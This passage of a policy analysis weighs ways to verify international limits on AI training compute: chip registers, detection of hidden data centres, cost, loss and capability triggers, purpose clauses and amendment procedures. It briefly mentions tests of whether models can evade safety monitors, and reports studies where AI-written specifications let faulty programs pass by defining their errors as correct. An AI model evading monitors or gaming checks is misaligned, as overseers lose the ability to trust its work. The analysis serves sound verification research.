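Under the site-based rule, all 70,000 chips could lawfully be outside the declared facilities. With a limit of 16 chips per site, they would fill 4,375 exempt sites. They could also all be in one illegal data centre, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than 17 days at half its peak speed. The inventory total would be the same in both cases, and the party has no duty to explain it.

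A complete register would break down the total. For example, owners might register 41,000 chips at small sites and 6,000 on their way to buyers, and produce certificates of destruction for another 18,000. That leaves 5,000 chips with no entry. Officials can ask the last recorded holder of each one what happened to it, and a holder who can't answer has broken the rule even if nobody finds the chip. These 5,000 chips still matter because together they could reach 10^26 operations in less than eight months. But an error of 0.5% in the production figure would also produce a gap of 5,000, so the manufacturers' records would have to be very accurate.

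A register also consists of declarations, and some may be false. Officials can test them by asking to see a random sample of chips. If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one false entry is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the 41,000 chips registered at small sites are missing, checking a sample of 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Officials would need access to some small sites but would not have to visit thousands.

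Several designs include such records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a unique identifier for each of the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly with an exemption for people who own only a few. They consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary.

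MIRI's draft combines the two approaches. Officials would track new chips from production until their installation in a declared cluster, and broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Parties would register the chips in covered clusters but not every loose chip. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once parties have catalogued the clusters, and they rely partly on whistleblowers to report anyone who gathers loose chips into a new cluster. If many existing chips do remain at small sites, they will leave an unexplained difference like the 70,000.

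A register still depends on a definition, because someone has to decide which chips belong in it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave the precise definition to an annex. If manufacturers also made 50,000 capable processors that fell just outside that definition, neither the production total nor the register would include them, and the accounts could still balance exactly.

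### Searching for undeclared sites

The real inventory is less complete than the invented one. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Knowing which company owns a chip is much less useful to an inspector than knowing which building it is in.

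Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster, but it does not suggest that anyone has built one. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so smuggling could explain part of the difference.

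Satellites and power records can help investigators find sites, but both work much better for large ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would take to reach two training limits if its chips ran at half their peak speed.

| Size in H100s | Continuous power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
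| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | Almost 4 months | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | About 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small units like those on many commercial buildings | About 32 years | Almost 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody has tried to hide them. The figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the physical explanation, that smaller sites need less distinctive cooling, is convincing.

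Power records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is few enough to investigate, though the count probably omits some. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers also use power on that scale. Even a large, steady load could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

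Combining satellite and power evidence is useful when a data centre resembles a warehouse but draws far too much power for one. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two kinds of evidence as independent, so that together they narrow the list of suspects more than either could alone. But small sites are hard to detect with either kind, so their failures are likely to be correlated, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

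With a limit of 10^26 operations, the weakness may be tolerable, because a single site that satellites would probably miss would usually need years to reach that limit. If the limit falls to 10^24, even a site that fits in a 12-metre container could reach it in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searching for hidden sites to become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known facilities does.

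*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds customs and financial records to the possible evidence. An unexplained rise in chip imports, for example, could indicate an undeclared data centre. Such records can reveal a purchase even if the building looks ordinary. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements. They rely more on whistleblowers, national intelligence and tracing chips from the factory. These methods could still work if a party divided its chips among small sites. MIRI argues that more sites also need more technicians, any of whom might talk.

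These methods also take time. MIRI's draft gives parties 120 days to place all covered clusters in declared facilities. But under the plan in its appendix, officials would find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters in about two years. For much of that period, a verifier who finds no undeclared small cluster has little reason to conclude that none exists.

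Even when a search finds chips, the declaration rule determines whether they prove a violation. Under MIRI's draft, a building with 15 H100s is lawful unless intelligence officers can link it to others. If every owner had to register every chip, officers could prove a violation from that building alone by finding serial numbers that were missing from the register.

### The cost of covering smaller sites

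A lower limit brings more ordinary computing under the agreement. Even the 1 MW registry that Scher and Thiergart suggest could cover thousands or tens of thousands of data centres. Baker and colleagues restrict their plan to thousands of high-end chips partly because rules for small-scale computing could require intrusion into consumer hardware. Such rules would also need more precise measurements.

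Rahman argues that the memory limit places little burden on ordinary users. Typical research workstations have four to eight processors, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, half of the limit. But some newer chips have 144 GB each, and nine of them would exceed the 1,280 GB limit, which equals the memory of 16 H100s. Drafters would have to review the memory limit as hardware changes, just as they would a limit on training compute.

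Registration might be a small burden, but MIRI's draft also requires owners of covered clusters to accept monitoring. Some would have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous because many people already rent computing in the cloud. It could be more of a burden for a hospital that keeps patient data on its own premises, or for an intelligence agency that wants no foreign inspectors. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may find this unfair.

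Small owners could report less to a register of every chip, perhaps only a serial number, an owner and a location. The register would still be a large database of who owns computing power and where they keep it. Baker and colleagues note that an adversary could use declared locations to choose military targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the locations of nuclear bases. Baker and colleagues also consider ownership information less sensitive than model weights or records of what the chips are doing. This may reassure a government more than a private owner whose home address is in the register.

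Exempting people who own a few chips would protect most households but create another group of chips that the inventory can't account for, while exempting no one could mean registering gaming computers. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer machines could eventually become dangerous if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year. They doubt that governments could monitor such machines and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their agreement also restricts research into more efficient training. Mueller, a sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, goes further, arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing all of it would be unrealistic at best. His objection is strong against a register of every processor but much weaker against one limited to specialised chips from a few manufacturers.

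## Repairs: does a second, differently written rule catch what the first misses?

MIRI's added memory limit helps because some sites that stay under a computing-speed limit still exceed a memory limit. Any second rule helps only where it catches cases the first rule misses.

Suppose rule A misses 5% of the conduct that would defeat an agreement's purpose, rule B misses 10%, and a party must report a project if either rule applies. A project then escapes only if both rules miss it, and Littlewood and Miller's formula for two different methods gives the probability:

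$$P(\text{both miss}) = q_A\,q_B + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Here q_A and q_B are the sizes of the two gaps, and the covariance measures how far they tend to coincide. If the gaps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and 0.5% of the conduct escapes. But if both rules rest on the same idea of a training run, B may miss everything that A misses, and then 5% escapes, the same as with rule A alone. Drafters who write B with A's gap in mind could reduce the share that escapes below 0.5%.

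Each rule also catches some innocent projects, which the parties never wanted to restrict. The table assumes 200 projects that would defeat the purpose and 1,000 innocent ones. It also assumes that A catches 4% of the innocent projects and B catches 6%, and that these errors are unrelated.

| How the rules combine | Missed if the gaps are unrelated | Missed if B shares A's gap | Innocent projects caught |
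|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A alone | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Either rule is enough | 1 | 10 | 98 |
| Both rules must apply | 29 | 20 | 2 |

The second rule catches nine more of the projects that matter if its gaps are unrelated to the first rule's, but catches nothing extra if the two rules share a gap. In both cases it burdens 58 more innocent projects. If drafters join the rules with "and", the second rule makes the agreement easier to escape, because a project has to avoid only one of them.

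### Triggers based on cost

New York's RAISE Act originally combined two rules, applying to a model above 10^26 operations only if it also cost more than $100 million in computing. At $2 per chip-hour, with H100s running at half their peak rate, a developer could have reached 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. At $1 per chip-hour, it could have reached 3.6 × 10^26.

Casper and colleagues favour separate triggers for cost and compute, so that crossing either one is enough. This avoids the problem with requiring both, but the two triggers may still miss mostly the same models. Computing cost is chip-hours multiplied by a price, so a more efficient training method reduces it along with the number of operations.

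In the data-writing case, training the new model on 8 × 10^25 operations costs about $44 million at the same price, while the whole project costs about $78 million. A $50 million trigger therefore catches the project only if it also counts the cost of generating the text. Changing the unit from operations to dollars makes no difference unless the drafters also change the list of activities the rule covers.

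A cost rule is less likely to miss the same projects as a computation rule if it also counts other spending, such as licences for data or wages for people who grade a model's answers. A project that saves computation by buying better data might then exceed the cost limit. Companies already keep financial accounts, and auditors know how to check them. But a state programme that runs its own chips may have no market price to report, and related companies can charge each other whatever suits them. There is little direct evidence for this repair. The case for it rests on reasoning about what the two measures have in common, which is not very encouraging.

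### Accounting for every chip-hour

The toy agreement already requires operators to account for everything their chips do, and sensors can check the totals using Baker and colleagues' bookkeeping. In the data-writing case, the reported figures match the sensor readings and nothing happens, because the agreement doesn't limit the total. Accounting becomes a second rule only if the agreement attaches a consequence to the recorded figures.

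Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, attach one. Their plan, published in November by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would limit the share of computing that a company spends on improving AI capabilities. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the model and data involved, and, for jobs that run a finished model, whether the output goes into training.
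2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. They also convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how much computing stood idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

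In their example, a company initially uses 66% of its computing for capabilities work and reduces that share to 20%, mostly by serving more customers. The 66% includes 2% that served customers but produced text the company later trained on. Their definition of capabilities work also includes data generation, so it would cover both parts of the data-writing case. Like other company-wide limits, theirs would also cover an efficient developer.

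The weak point is again a definition. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they concede that "it's hard to give a crisp definition". They reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use work outside it to advance capabilities much. That test is sensible for a draft, but it requires judging effects that researchers often can't predict. Westover and Sheffield handle this with a more modest aim, which is that experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity even when they disagree about how useful it is. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible, which reduces disputes but would exclude a small experiment that leads to a much better algorithm.

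Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they argue, error could stay at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and auditors have not measured it. Its meaning also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, nearly a third more than the limit. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 21.2%. To measure part of the error, two auditors could independently classify the same logged jobs. Their disagreements would reveal unclear boundaries, but not jobs missing from the log or a boundary that both draw in the wrong place.

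A limit on a share also allows a company to double its capabilities work by doubling its stock of chips, since the percentage stays the same. International drafters would probably want a limit on the amount too. The accounts cover only the chips that auditors know about, so this rule would miss the split-site case, as the first one does.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. But they argue convincingly that almost any other restriction on AI development also needs something like these accounts of chip use, because a company could ignore the restriction on some of its chips and hide or misreport that work. Chip-use accounting may therefore be more useful as a support for other rules than as a rule of its own.

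### Limits on how well a model predicts text

A rule could also measure the model instead of the work that went into it. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average surprise over N tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction means a lower loss. Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

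OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

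A limit on loss would close the gap that Anthropic's compute disclosure revealed. If a better algorithm produces the same model with a third of the operations, the operation count falls but the loss does not change. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes this argument in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes: perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

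But loss ignores the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, which is Kaplan's main objection. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used. They pair OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The last two columns of the table apply two invented limits.

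| Model | Loss | Capability score | Loss below 0.89? | Score above 141? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |

The loss limit catches GPT-4.5 but lets through two models that are more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. He chose these examples to illustrate this point, so they establish that the two measures can disagree, but not how often.

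One could still defend a loss limit that catches GPT-4.5. A model with a low loss is a better starting point for reinforcement learning, so the limit restricts what a developer could make next. On that view, the loss limit and the capability score protect against different things, and an agreement could use both.

Whether a loss limit complements a compute limit depends on how a developer makes its model more capable. The loss limit catches efficient pre-training that escapes the compute limit. If the compute limit counts reinforcement learning, it may catch heavy use of it that the loss limit misses. But a developer that does a modest amount of very effective reinforcement learning on a modest base model could escape both. Epoch AI's guess that o1 took less than 10% more computation than GPT-4o suggests that this is a realistic route. Both rules assume that larger pre-training runs produce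 more capable models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already pointed out that laws on frontier AI mostly rely on this assumption, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough that later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on pre-training loss alone would come too late.

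Companies can also influence the measurement. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that, but they expect subtler versions. In some cases it may be unclear whether a company is gaming the definition, because it might have switched from next-token prediction to another training objective for ordinary research reasons. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the loss doesn't reflect.

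Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models assign the same total surprise of 900 to a passage, and one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared text on which to test every company's models. OpenAI staff responded to the criticism by saying that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are probably right, but careless definitions get into standards when everyone agrees that someone will adjust the measure later.

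A limit on finished models also leaves companies free to improve their methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, lists this among the problems Anthropic raised, along with the incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. If the limit later ends, or someone steals the unused methods, capabilities could rise very quickly. Larsen and colleagues take this danger seriously and would prefer a version that also restricts research on pre-training algorithms. They still support the simple limit because it would gain time and create a standard that companies could amend.

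### Testing what a model can do

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check these measures. IFP also proposes a rule that depends on abilities. If AI systems automated AI research in ways likely to pose severe risks, the government would encourage companies to move computing and talent to other uses, such as new applications of existing AI.

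Capability triggers come closest to measuring what the drafters of a compute limit wanted to know. They would catch the model in the data-writing case, the efficient Claude models and the products of reinforcement learning, but only if someone tests them. If an agreement requires tests only for models above 10^26 operations, the two rules combine as in the last row of the first table, and every model below the compute limit is exempt from the test too. The test has to apply to models that the compute rule does not cover, such as all models above 10^24 operations, or every model that a party's staff use for AI research.

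The quality of the tests is another concern. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that commitments tied to capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, which are "not on track" to fill that role. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the test no longer contains anything difficult enough.

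These errors have little to do with how many operations a developer counts, so a well-designed capability test should catch more of what a compute limit misses than a cost trigger would. No one has estimated how much the test and the limit would both miss. Both fail when a model is at a site verifiers don't know about, because they can't test the model or count its operations there.

The other objection is timing. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but cannot measure capability until there is a model to test. If the agreement is meant to prevent parties from creating certain models, a test can only show that a party has already created one. Testing at earlier stages of training would give some warning, but it would require more frequent access to a model the developer wants to keep secret.

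### Clauses that appeal to purpose

Drafters could instead forbid conduct that defeats the agreement's purpose, whatever the detailed rules permit. Tax law offers the longest experience with this approach, because taxpayers constantly look for transactions that satisfy a rule's text but avoid the tax it was meant to impose. Many countries have therefore adopted a general anti-avoidance rule. Canada's dates from 1988 and lets the authorities deny a tax benefit if a transaction abuses the provisions it relies on.

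The Supreme Court of Canada applied the country's general anti-avoidance rule in 2023 to a company called Deans Knight, in a case that closely resembles a shared specification loophole. A Canadian company can usually deduct past losses from later profits, but the law restricts this when someone acquires control of the company and changes its business. "Control" meant enough voting shares to elect a majority of the board. An investor used contracts to direct the company's affairs while holding fewer votes than that, so nobody had acquired control as the law defined it. The company then started a new business and used about $90 million in old losses and other deductions. Seven of the eight judges still ruled against the company because the arrangement defeated the purpose of the restriction.

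So a purpose clause can catch conduct that complies with a clear definition, but the same case shows that this can take years and that judges can disagree. The key transactions took place in 2008 and 2009, and the final decision came some fourteen years later. The Tax Court decided for the company, and an appeal court reversed it. In an earlier case, *Canada Trustco* (2005), the Supreme Court sided with the taxpayer and held that the taxpayer should have the benefit of the doubt if the abuse is unclear. A state that relied on a plausible reading of an AI agreement would ask for the same benefit of the doubt.

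Under Britain's version, adopted in 2013, the tax authority must consult a panel of independent experts before applying the rule. The panel gives its opinion on whether the taxpayer's arrangements were a reasonable course of action. The authority does not have to accept that opinion, but a court must take it into account. An AI agreement could have a similar panel, which would gradually build up a set of published examples for developers to consult.

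Tax authorities can demand documents, and taxpayers have to accept the court's decision. Treaty inspectors would lack these advantages, since states seldom give a foreign body that much power over their security programmes. International law requires states to interpret treaties in good faith and in the light of their object and purpose, but interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, and a number such as 10^26 leaves little room for it. The general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons gave governments firm grounds to object to an unlisted agent, but it did not help inspectors work out where to look for it.

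A purpose clause is also hard to check with a chip or a cryptographic proof, because both need a condition that a program can calculate. Someone would first have to turn the agreement's purpose into another definition, which may have gaps of its own. In the data-writing case, the proof would still output "no" with a purpose clause in force.

The machines could instead preserve the facts for people to judge. Chips would record each job, a proof would confirm that the record is complete, and the record would stay sealed unless a panel found good reason to open part of it. The engineer in the data-writing case would then have a breach to allege, and the panel could check her account. But secrets might come out whenever the panel was persuaded, so parties would bargain hard over what counts as good reason.

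AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises another objection to broad discretion. It considers a domestic regime that would regulate companies by the risk they create, and calls a well-run version ideal, but judges the approach less robust to malicious or incompetent governments because risk assessment is subjective. Similarly, a state could use a purpose clause to accuse a rival of cheating even if the rival had followed every rule.

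### Testing a definition before anyone signs

A draft is much easier to correct than a treaty. The most direct method is adversarial review, in which a team tries to design a project that satisfies the draft but still produces what the agreement is meant to prevent. Researchers found the faults in Wi-Fi and DNSSEC this way, and Rahman's modelling led MIRI to its memory limit.

A review produces a list of gaps but does not show how many remain. Two teams that work separately can give a rough idea, by a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. If the first team finds n_1 gaps, the second finds n_2, and m gaps appear on both lists, the estimated total is

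$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1\, n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 gaps, with 6 in common. The estimate is 20, and together they have found 16, so about four are still missing. But the formula assumes that every gap is equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others obscure, both teams will find the obvious ones, so the overlap m will be too large and the estimate too low. Eckhardt and Lee's result for programmers applies here to reviewers. Drafters should treat the estimate as a minimum and choose teams with different backgrounds, such as chip engineers and tax lawyers.

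In a second method, separate groups translate the draft into formal logic and a program compares the translations. Let T be the set of conduct that a text permits and I the set that its authors intend to permit. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) calls a formal specification sound if T ⊆ I and complete if I ⊆ T. A loophole is conduct in T but not in I, so it makes the text unsound. A text is incomplete if it forbids conduct its authors intend to permit.

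Dai and colleagues asked AI models to turn descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. Simple voting failed because the models repeated each other's mistakes. One task asked for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, one model made the same error eight times, allowing the answer −1 for every list. Five attempts were right, so voting selected the faulty specification.

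Dai and colleagues then built two formal languages for each task, designed so that a model could not copy the structure of a specification from one into the other. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved that versions in the two languages had the same meaning. When two versions were both wrong, the chance that they were wrong in the same way fell from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on a harder set. They attribute the remaining shared errors partly to both languages having come from the same first attempts.

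Agreement in this stricter test was better evidence than a vote, but far from conclusive. Between 44% and 81% of the accepted specifications were right, depending on the model, the tasks and the standard of correctness. The method also accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks in the first set and 9% in the harder one. A drafter could tolerate that, since an unresolved clause goes back to people.

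Disagreement was useful too. Another task asked whether any rotation of one word appears inside another, without mentioning the case where the word is empty. For an empty word, eight of ten versions in one language returned "no", and all ten in the other returned "yes". Each set looked consistent on its own, so the gap in the description became apparent only when the two were compared.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models written requirements, each paired with a program, and asked for a formal specification to check each program against. In 903 cases the program was wrong, which the models were not told, and a faithful specification should have made the check fail. Each model wrote a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful for only about a quarter of these faulty programs.

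Most of the other specifications had errors in form, misstated the requirement or were too complicated to classify. But 185 of them, about 11% of those with valid syntax, let the faulty program pass. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the fault, and 111 defined the program's mistaken behaviour as correct. Repeated correction raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%. For the strongest model, though, the share peaked after the first round and then fell, perhaps because further feedback moved its specifications closer to the faulty code.

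Drafters face a similar temptation when they start from industry practice. If they define training compute the way developers already count it, the definition will fit current records well but will also omit whatever developers leave out. A definition that every company meets without effort therefore deserves some suspicion.

Neither study deals with the central problem, because both assume that an existing written requirement is correct. To find an omission like the toy agreement's, a comparison needs one side that does not start from the draft. For example, drafters could give one group the text and another only a statement of its purpose, then ask both to classify the same hundred imaginary projects. The second group might well say that the data-writing case should count. Its members would sometimes disagree, which is useful to know before signature. If experts cannot apply the purpose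 to examples, a purpose clause will not work.

### Who can change the rule afterwards

Some gaps will appear only after an agreement is signed, so the agreement needs a way to close them. The procedure matters because a party that benefits from a gap may be able to block the repair.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can be changed in two ways. For chemicals already on its lists, the parties can tighten the schedule by an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries is enough, and the decision binds all parties six months after formal notice. They have done this repeatedly, for instance in 2007 to phase out one family of refrigerants sooner. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed to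 add HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced some of the banned chemicals, and that amendment came into force in 2019.

A similar division in an AI agreement would make it quick to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and slow to change which operations count. Fixing a shared specification loophole requires the opposite, because the counting rule is at fault and the number may be fine. Drafters could put the counting rule in a technical annex and let the parties change it by the faster route. States would probably accept this only with protection against surprise, such as a notice period or a limit on how far one change can extend the rule.

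The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster route for changing its lists. A change recommended by the executive council takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days, and a single objection sends it to the full conference. Even with this procedure, the Novichok amendment took 27 months, and it followed a fatal attack. A gap in a counting rule would create less pressure to act than an attack does.

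Inspectors and staff are likely to see a gap first, but in most treaties only governments can propose a change. Under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, either a state or the World Health Organization can ask for control of a new substance, and the UN's drug commission can tell states to apply provisional controls while it waits for the full assessment. An AI inspectorate with the same right as the WHO could report the data-writing case as a flaw in the rule without accusing anyone of a breach. Provisional reporting would then show the parties how many projects the flaw affects before they vote on a permanent change.

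A majority could use faster amendment to loosen a rule or to burden one rival. Requiring more votes to relax a definition than to tighten it would reduce the risk of loosening but somewhat increase the risk of burdening a rival.

### How strong the evidence is for each repair

The table ranks the repairs by how well evidence supports the claim that they catch what a first rule misses.

| Rank | Repair | Best evidence | What it probably leaves open |
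|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial review of the draft | Attackers' methods found real gaps in Wi-Fi, DNSSEC and MIRI's draft | Gaps that no reviewer thinks of |
| 2 | Purpose clause with a panel or court | Rulings against taxpayers who had obeyed the text | Conduct nobody reports; states that reject the ruling |
| 3 | Comparing independent readings | Experiments in which comparison exposed unclear text | Clear text with an omission |
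| 4 | Fast amendment | Decades of use in environmental and drug treaties | Everything that happens before the change |
| 5 | Capability tests | Scores that separate models with the same loss | Untested models; abilities the tests miss |
| 6 | Loss limit | Published losses, which also reveal its gap | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| 7 | Chip-use accounting with a limit | A detailed design and its authors' estimates | Undeclared chips; disputed categories |
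| 8 | Separate cost trigger | Reasoning about how costs arise | Most of what a compute limit misses |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. The experimental evidence for comparison is stronger than any evidence for purpose clauses. But the experiments concern ambiguity, while the Canadian ruling concerned a clear definition that somebody had deliberately stayed outside.

Chip-use accounting ranks low because it is new. It catches the data-writing case more directly than the other measurable rules do. A company could test it without waiting for a treaty by publishing a few months of accounts and having two auditors classify the jobs separately.
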